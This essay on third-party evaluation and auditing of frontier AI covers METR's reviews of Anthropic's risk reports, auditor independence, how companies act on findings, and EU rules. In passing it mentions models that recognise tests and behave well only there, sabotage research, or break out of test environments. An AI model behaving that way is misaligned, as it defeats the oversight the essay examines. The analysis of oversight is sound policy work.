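In a review published in May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the case for it. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had found that people seldom give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility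 that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can see which faults it found before Anthropic could fix them.

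The 20 October review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

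Limited capability is a sensible reason for agreeing, but it soon goes out of date, because the agreement has to be reconsidered whenever the models become more capable. An agreement based mainly on alignment training or monitoring might have carried over to the next model. METR published its review 97 days after the 15 July cut-off for the models in Anthropic's report, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in that time.

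### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

On 5 November METR published two linked documents, a review of the August report's section on automated research and a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to.

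Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
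| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, drawing on other evidence too | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone are compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later rise look bigger than it was. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. METR's overall figure therefore depends heavily on its other evidence, much of which the public can't see.

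METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Brinsa describes one researcher who used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tries far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this very little weight, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and perhaps none will lead to a better model.

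METR's most useful finding may be the difference between the public and unpublished versions of a sentence in Anthropic's August report. The public version described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The unpublished version, according to Brinsa, gave a best guess slightly under two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the unpublished figures for one of the company's leading indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public sentence was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a criticism nobody could have made from the public report alone.

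The difference matters because the threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating the work. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its review of the August report, calling it plausible that the July models had crossed it. The baseline is part of the difficulty, because if Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was higher than its average from March 2024 to October 2025, doubling that average would not be enough.

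At the start of November, before METR published, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and specifically did not base the statement on what it had observed in current ones. METR's evidence was mostly about the recent past, so the two reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the order of events is no evidence that the review caused the announcement.

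Anthropic's redactions make all this harder to check. METR reports that some were difficult to describe without revealing what the company wanted removed. According to Brinsa, METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The danger of helping competitors is real, because if the redacted evidence shows which uses of AI help research most, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, which is the outcome METR is worried about.

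Some of the most important conclusions of METR's assessment rest largely on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes from the assessment that nothing METR observed would prevent further acceleration, but readers can only partly tell how hard METR looked for such a bottleneck. Press coverage leaves out more detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range of uncertainty.

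### How close these reviews come to an audit

| Review | Claim under review | Evidence | Anthropic's control over the text | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Anthropic's report, some non-public material and METR's own tests | Not the main limit; METR published two versions | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | Agreed as a best guess, but found the case inadequate |
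| 5 November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, and acceleration below a factor of 2 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information | Agreed that risk was low, but disputed how Anthropic described the acceleration |

The reviews' strongest points are that each one checks an identifiable claim and ends in a plain judgement. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since vague statements about risk would be harder to contradict. Even so, the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" is much easier to test than the claim "low".

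The reviews differ most in whether the reviewers had sufficient evidence. The October reviewers described their work as lightweight. They could find holes in Anthropic's reasoning but could not establish whether the safeguards worked as described. In November, METR had enough evidence to form its own estimate, although readers did not have enough to check it. Neither review was an audit of the whole company, and METR doesn't present them that way. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the October review probably falls at or below AAL-1. The November review had access closer to AAL-2 but covered only one question.

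In all four of its 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating but criticised the reasoning behind it. The ratings may have been right, but it is also easier for a reviewer to dispute a company's arguments than to announce that its models are dangerous. The reviews alone don't show which of these explains the agreement, and METR's willingness to reject a rating will only be tested when it thinks one is wrong.

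### Independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges relies partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

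Anthropic sets a lower bar, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, since it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Its operational independence is less clear, because companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing those tokens would affect its daily work.

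Payment is only one way a client can influence an auditor. Anthropic chose METR, decides what it can see, and can end the relationship. The terms improved considerably between the October and November reviews, but Anthropic still decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. A listed company that dismisses its financial auditor has to tell investors and find another, whereas a developer can stop inviting METR and continue as before.

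METR's record is the best reply to Gyges, since it does not support the idea that METR goes easy on Anthropic. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, when the company could have suppressed the review. In November it disputed a statement that the company's own threshold depended on. Jurkovic and colleagues also report that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and changed none of the conclusions. However, METR did all this with Anthropic's permission, which supports Gyges's complaint about authority.

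Staff also move between developers and the organisations that check them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Brundage led policy research there before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Such moves are hard to avoid when few people outside the companies understand how frontier models work. Moves in the other direction are more troubling, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves both ways, though each one would keep someone with rare skills out of a small field for months.

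A shared outlook is harder to deal with than a conflict of interest because it can cause mistakes even when nobody is biased. People at METR and Anthropic have read the same papers, worry about the same disasters and measure progress with similar benchmarks. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This could mean that both are right, or that both rely too heavily on benchmarks and overlook how much research consists of deciding what to try. A shared outlook would not always favour the company, either. Cotra's post on the November assessment has a subtitle stating that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which would not reassure Anthropic. The obvious remedy is a second evaluator with different assumptions, ideally one that doubts the whole framework.

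Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different professional background, but it also has a large business helping corporate clients adopt Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture's evaluators may be scrupulous and well separated from its sales teams, but financial auditing has a long history of trouble with firms that have other business ties to the companies they audit.

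### Who should pay and who should choose

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until its collapse in 2001. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost it both. The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit, requires independent board members to hire and oversee the auditor, and makes the lead partner step aside after five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

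The easiest model for AI to adopt is for developers to hire and pay their own auditors, because developers have plenty of money and demand would quickly attract new firms. But an auditor who wants the contract next year has a reason to be lenient this year. Inspections reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits examined. Inspectors pick many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, accounting has had more than a century to develop its standards, and AI auditors should expect to do worse at first.

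A public fund could pay auditors from a levy on all developers, so that their fees would not depend on a client's goodwill. But if developers still chose their auditors, a strict one could lose its next contract. Donors already fund METR in a roughly similar way, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donations protect an auditor from its clients but make it dependent on donors, who may have strong views about AI.

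If a regulator assigned the auditors, developers could not choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. The best evidence that this works comes from an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. For about half the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

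The result is encouraging, but it reflects three reforms combined and doesn't isolate the effect of any one. It also depended on measurements that a second person could repeat, as an inspector can by putting a new probe into a chimney. Checking METR's judgement that catastrophic risk is low would mean repeating most of the work, and a second team might honestly disagree. Having a regulator assign auditors also requires a regulator that can tell a good AI auditor from a bad one, and it exposes the choice to political pressure.

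Brundage and colleagues ask for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and for standard terms of engagement. These are reasonable first steps because companies and auditors could adopt them immediately, without a new agency. In the long run, having a regulator assign auditors is probably the better arrangement, once there are enough of them.

### Too few auditors and too few standards

There are currently too few specialists to carry out thorough third-party audits. Between 22 September and 5 November, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, written testimony to the US Senate, a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, and three documents on Anthropic. METR has just raised $71 million, so money is not its main constraint. The November assessment occupied about two and a half people for eleven weeks. METR says a thorough assessment of loss-of-control risk should cover three subjects: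 alignment, control and the acceleration of research. If each subject took as many people at each of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, continuous coverage would need 2.5 × 3 × 4 = 30 full-time specialists. This estimate excludes work on biological weapons, hacking and security, as well as all other developers.

Brundage and colleagues propose ways to expand the supply of audits without lowering their quality. They would accredit auditors, with separate endorsements for specialities, and give legal protection to those who follow good practice. A body modelled on the PCAOB could revoke accreditation. To create demand, they would use insurers and government purchasing rules. Illinois has gone further by making audits a legal duty. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that would gain business or influence if auditing grew, including Apollo Research, Transluce and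 the testing company UL Solutions. These ties are a reason to read the proposal carefully, though few people without them know enough to write one.

A lack of standards may be a deeper problem for third-party audits than a lack of people to do them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Accountants use methods their profession has agreed on to check statements that every company makes in the same form. AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra concludes that evidence about risk should be public, because a field can't develop standards if it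 has to rely on the opaque judgement of a few insiders.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency can never be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. They conclude that someone trustworthy has to examine those details on the public's behalf. Anthropic gives much the same reason for working with METR.

The November assessment supports both arguments. Only someone with private access could have noticed that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.97. But standards normally develop when researchers test each other's reasoning and improve on each other's methods, and they can't do that with METR's work here because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Auditors can already do useful work on narrow factual claims, such as what share of internal activity a company monitors, how long warnings wait for review, or whether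 a public figure matches the private one. Cotra's objection is hard to answer when the claim is that catastrophic risk is low. An accreditation scheme set up now would have to certify people in methods that the people who use them don't trust, and companies would soon have an interest in keeping those methods unchanged.

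## How companies respond to findings

METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, but only Anthropic can change its models, its monitoring or its release dates. An evaluation therefore reduces risk only if several other things go right as well:

1. A test finds a hazard. It may miss one because of weak elicitation, or because the model recognises the test and behaves well.
2. The finding reaches someone with the authority to act. At Anthropic, for example, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.
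3. That person has a reason to act. Repairs cost money and can postpone a launch, and outside evaluators usually have no power to demand them.
4. The action works. A new filter may stop the reported attack but not a reworded one.
5. Someone checks the result. The UK AI Security Institute could not do this for GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

Better testing improves only the start of this chain. Suppose each of the first four steps succeeds 80% of the time and nobody checks the repairs. The company would then remove 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the hazards. Perfect tests would raise that to 0.8³ ≈ 51%. If the company instead kept its imperfect tests but checked every repair and retried the failed ones once, 96% of repairs would succeed, and it would remove almost as many hazards, 0.8³ × 0.96 ≈ 49%.

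The weakest part of the process at present is probably companies' reason to act on findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which also set its terms. Companies do sometimes act even when it sets them back. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent wave of misalignment incidents. But those incidents had already affected outsiders and embarrassed the companies, so the slowdowns are weaker evidence that companies would respond the same way to a bad test result alone.

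The GPT-5.5 case shows why the final check matters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and noted that companies don't have to listen to evaluators. Even the evidence that the model's safeguards stopped other red-teamers' jailbreaks comes from OpenAI's own report.

The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more radical criticism that developers may carry on until a third party demonstrates a danger, which puts the burden of proof on the public. Developers have occasionally accepted the burden, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. If developers had to bear it for every risk, they would have to stop, because nobody can yet prove by testing that a frontier model is aligned.

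### The possible responses

According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), companies' internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then its mitigations, and outside assessors can support both stages. If the mitigations are inadequate, the company has six main options, which it can combine.

| Response | What it can address | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Harmful tendencies, or a failure to refuse | The model may learn to behave well only in situations like the test |
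| Add safeguards | Misuse by customers | Attackers may find a way round them, and they don't protect stolen weights |
| Restrict access | Misuse by people the company hasn't vetted | Legitimate users lose access too, and the company's own agents may keep theirs |
| Delay training or release | Too little time to understand or repair the problem | A delayed release does nothing about risks from internal use |
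| Strengthen security | Theft of the weights, and agents that break out of their test environment | It doesn't stop customers from misusing the model |
| Withdraw the model | A danger that appears after release | The harm may already have happened, and nobody can recall published weights |

A company's response has to match the hazard. If an evaluator finds that a model sabotages research, for example, filtering customers' requests will not help the company's own researchers. Companies may still be tempted to choose a filter because adding one is usually quicker than retraining the model and doesn't delay the launch by much.

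### What safety frameworks commit companies to do

Companies could reduce this temptation by deciding in advance how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, examined how far they have done so. It covers the 12 companies that had published safety frameworks, out of the 18 that promised to at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

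SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, and these four areas count equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers initially scored the frameworks, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

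The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. The low scores partly reflect a deliberately ambitious standard, but the gap between the median and 54% is harder to excuse because at least one company had already adopted each of those provisions. The commitments most relevant to how companies respond to findings vary widely.

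| Commitment | Best score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75%, shared by six companies | 10 of the 12 score at least 50% |
| Stopping development if protections fall short | 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI | The other eight score 25% or less |
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | 10% | Nobody scores higher |
| An executive responsible for risk | 75%, Anthropic | Eight score 0% |
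| A board committee that oversees risk | 90%, OpenAI and Naver | Nine score 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50%, Microsoft | Seven score 0% |
| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | All 12 score 0% |

Few companies have committed to a particular decision, though most have written down how they will decide. No framework contains a target such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%, so a company can nearly always argue that its safeguards are good enough. Several companies also judge risk relative to competitors. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Such a clause is understandable under competition, but if every company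 has one, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

The scores have serious limits. SaferAI assessed only the frameworks, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly, and one that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share its evaluation results. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is sensible, and a company can set a threshold too high to be useful. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

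Some companies have weakened their published commitments. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and the final framework, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. In February 2025 xAI had committed to external red teaming of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside red teams unredacted versions of its publications. SaferAI points out that a company may change its document without changing its practice. But unless the company explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

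Anthropic gave detailed reasons when it removed its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026. A later revision of SaferAI's paper discusses this change, but its scores still apply to version 2.2 from May 2025, so Anthropic's 50% score for stopping development is out of date.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to expert reviewers cited in July by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers were working on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which describes the companies' frameworks as having "weak teeth" and sometimes lacking clear decision authority. OpenAI still paused some of its training a month later, so a company may stop even when its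 commitment is weak. But with such a weak commitment, nobody outside the company could have predicted the pause or insisted on it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research on how well AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. That order is discouraging for severe risks, because pauses and filters don't help much once someone has stolen the weights.

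### Who hears about a finding

The frameworks also describe how test results are supposed to reach decision-makers. Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse decisions.

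Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, similar reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision and shared it with the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, also received the reports. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a separate way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

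Under Amazon's framework, when a test result exceeds a critical threshold, a report goes to the executive in charge of the model development team, the chief security officer and lawyers. This quickly gives senior leaders a clear warning, but the development executive also has a strong interest in the model's success. A trigger based on thresholds could also miss problems that aren't about capability, such as a monitor that doesn't cover some of the company's agents. SaferAI found no structured reporting in the frameworks of xAI and Cohere.

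Formal reports can't make executives act, but they make it harder for executives to claim later that they didn't know about the findings. Vague wording in a company's framework weakens this benefit. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that would oversee its decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

### The Belfer Center study

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026) is the broadest study so far of what companies do after outsiders find a problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected evaluation reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

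| Stage | Number | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | Published third-party evaluations of frontier models |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | Everything the reports found, whether good or bad |
| Adverse findings | 211 | Empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard |
| Significant risks | 179 | Findings that met risk criteria the authors had set in advance |
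| No specific public response | 154 of the 179 (86.0%) | No proportionate mitigation that the company had documented and attributed |
| Policy uptake | 40 of the 211 (19%) | Documented use by policymakers, with binding action in only one case |

The study used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard. This makes the findings harder for companies to dismiss, because the industry says it takes these dangers seriously. It also means the study may leave out harms the frameworks don't cover.

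To count as a response, a company must have taken a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The step must be proportionate to the risk, and the company must have documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A general statement that the company values outside research would not count, nor would a fix that only the evaluator had described publicly. Under this strict definition, companies responded to only 25 of the 179 significant findings (14%).

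The 86.0% figure is therefore not the share of findings that companies ignored. A company might have fixed a flaw without announcing it because describing the repair would help attackers. It might have already known about the problem, or removed it in the next model without crediting anyone. It might also have investigated and reasonably concluded that the evaluator was wrong. Companies had at most a few months to respond to findings from August 2026. Brundage and colleagues had already observed that public reporting on third-party assessments is inconsistent and often thin, so some records are likely to be missing even where a company did act.

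If companies had fixed half of the 154 findings without saying so, the true share with a response would be (25 + 77) ÷ 179 ≈ 57%, rather than 14%. The public evidence would be the same whether companies had fixed half of the 154 or done nothing about any of them.

The requirement for explicit attribution is still reasonable, because timing alone is poor evidence of cause. For example, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research five days after METR's assessment, but it gave its own reasons. Counting every safety measure that followed a related finding would have credited evaluators with many changes that companies had already planned.

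The real record could be worse than the published one, because a documented mitigation may not work and the study covers only public reports, which leaves out findings kept private by confidentiality agreements. The study's most secure conclusion, which is narrower than its headline number, is that for most of the serious problems outsiders have reported, the public has no way to confirm that the company fixed them.

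### How OpenAI answered METR's advice on gpt-oss

Outsiders can trace much of what happened when OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, in 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the model after release, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It therefore had to respond to any problem before publishing the weights.

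OpenAI therefore trained the model as an attacker might, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning, to see whether the model would reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, received an early draft of the research paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from tests on another model, o4-mini. METR's 17 recommendations, six of which it classed as highly urgent, went to OpenAI's researchers and Safety Advisory Group.

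| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a test that involves finding errors in biology protocols | Reran all the models on a corrected version, since the earlier one had overestimated performance |
| Fine-tune the model on data more like ProtocolQA | Added artificial protocols into which another model, o3, had inserted errors |
| Show how biology and hacking scores change as the model uses more computing power per task | Published this for one evaluation |
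| State the computing power, expertise and data that the imagined attacker has | Defined the attacker in the published paper |
| Separate refusals from a real lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing, with details of that training |
| Publish clear criteria for "High" capability and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

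The advice about ProtocolQA mattered because o3 was close to the "High" level and had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of the four biology tests. A fault in ProtocolQA, or training that prepared the model badly for it, could have affected the overall classification.

OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR's breakdown adds up to eight: 5 of 7 on elicitation, 2 of 6 on additional tests, and 1 of 3 requests for information. OpenAI did not adopt the only suggestion on mitigation, which METR considered a low priority. The ninth is probably the recommendation on criteria, which METR counts as only partly addressed. OpenAI gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others, and explained in the model card which recommendations it applied and why.

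OpenAI resisted the recommendation on criteria the most. It first told METR that it classified models through "a holistic process". When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The other five urgent recommendations improved one set of experiments, whereas published criteria would also have limited OpenAI's freedom to interpret later results.

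The case shows that a company can take detailed criticism seriously before an irreversible decision. It doesn't refute the Belfer Center's results, because METR was advising on how to test for a hazard and had not found one. The review was also narrow: recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR published its account in October under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on the advice about criteria, which was the most important recommendation. METR says its conclusions did not change, but readers lost some of the evidence about that follow-up.

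### Making responses more reliable

The Belfer Center study compares evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. Charnock and colleagues make more specific proposals for embedded assessments, most of which would also suit ordinary external tests.

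Under one proposal, each developer would make one senior safety employee formally accountable for reviewing findings and overseeing the response. Evaluators would then know whom to approach, and a finding would be less likely to get lost between the research, security and legal teams. The employee needs enough authority to delay a launch, or they could be blamed for problems they had no power to prevent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions, comes closest to this role. But SaferAI could not tell whether the officer is meant to make risk decisions or to challenge other people's, and one person would struggle to do both well.

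Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. This helps if an executive has a commercial reason to wait. OpenAI's board, for example, can already overrule management. But directors depend on management for much of their information, so evaluators should be able to send their findings directly to the board, without a summary written by the people whose decision they are questioning.

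Charnock and colleagues also ask the developer to publish a follow-up report that states which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then to report regularly on its progress. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss did the first part, stating which recommendations the company adopted. Under this proposal, companies would have to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation, which other experts could examine, and would get public credit for fixing problems. If such reports became routine, a future version of the Belfer study could distinguish companies that did nothing from those that acted without saying so. Some reports would have to stay vague to avoid helping attackers, but a company can usually confirm that it has repaired a flaw without explaining how.

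A plan without dates lets a company agree with a recommendation and postpone it indefinitely. Deadlines would help, but they would need to vary with the finding. A flaw in a public model may need a temporary fix within hours, while a change to training could reasonably take months. For a model with public weights, the only useful deadline is the release. Slow replies are also less useful in this industry than in most others because major models come out every few months, so a company that takes 90 days to answer may be discussing a model it is about to replace. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators list all unaddressed recommendations in public reports at least quarterly, which would put some pressure on companies that miss their own deadlines.

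Retesting is the only one of these remedies that shows directly whether the response worked. SecureBio could retest GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI supplied an updated version during the evaluation. Contracts could make this normal by reserving time and access for a second test after any serious finding, including a test of the exact configuration customers will use. The evaluator should repeat the original attack and try new ones, in case the developer has only trained the model to refuse the first set of prompts.

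## How regulators use evaluation results

A law can require retests even if a developer refuses a contract that guarantees them. Regulators can use evaluation results in four ways, which require different powers.

| Use | Power the regulator needs | Where the power exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about risks across the industry | To receive results and incident reports from every large developer | The EU and California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
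| Checking a company's statements | To see the evidence, test the model or penalise false claims | The EU can do all three; California can penalise false claims; Illinois adds an outside audit in 2028 |
| Triggering duties at a threshold | To set the threshold and establish who has crossed it | The EU and California, mostly by computing power |
| Permitting or stopping a release | To withhold permission or order a model off the market | The EU can order a model off the market; neither the EU nor any of the three states requires permission in advance |

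Legal thresholds are mostly based on the computing power used in training, which a developer knows without running any tests. This makes them easy to apply, but two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in capability. Thresholds that depend on test results, such as Anthropic's CB-1, mostly appear in companies' own safety frameworks, which the companies can change.

### The European Union

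The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also give a model trained with less computation the same classification, based partly on benchmark scores and capability evaluations.

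Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so how far it covers a model that a company uses only in-house is uncertain.

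The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how to evaluate models. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while other companies have to show it some other way. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers evaluations.

Under that chapter, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable by the criteria in its own framework. It must give the AI Office an unredacted report on the model by the time of release or, in some cases, up to 15 business days later. The office therefore learns far more than the public, but often not before customers get the model.

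Appendix 3.5 of the Code deals with outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues quote its main rule, that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** A signatory can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. This spares minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison, partly with light benchmarks. Such comparisons can be fragile, as when Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped places on the virology test after a software update.
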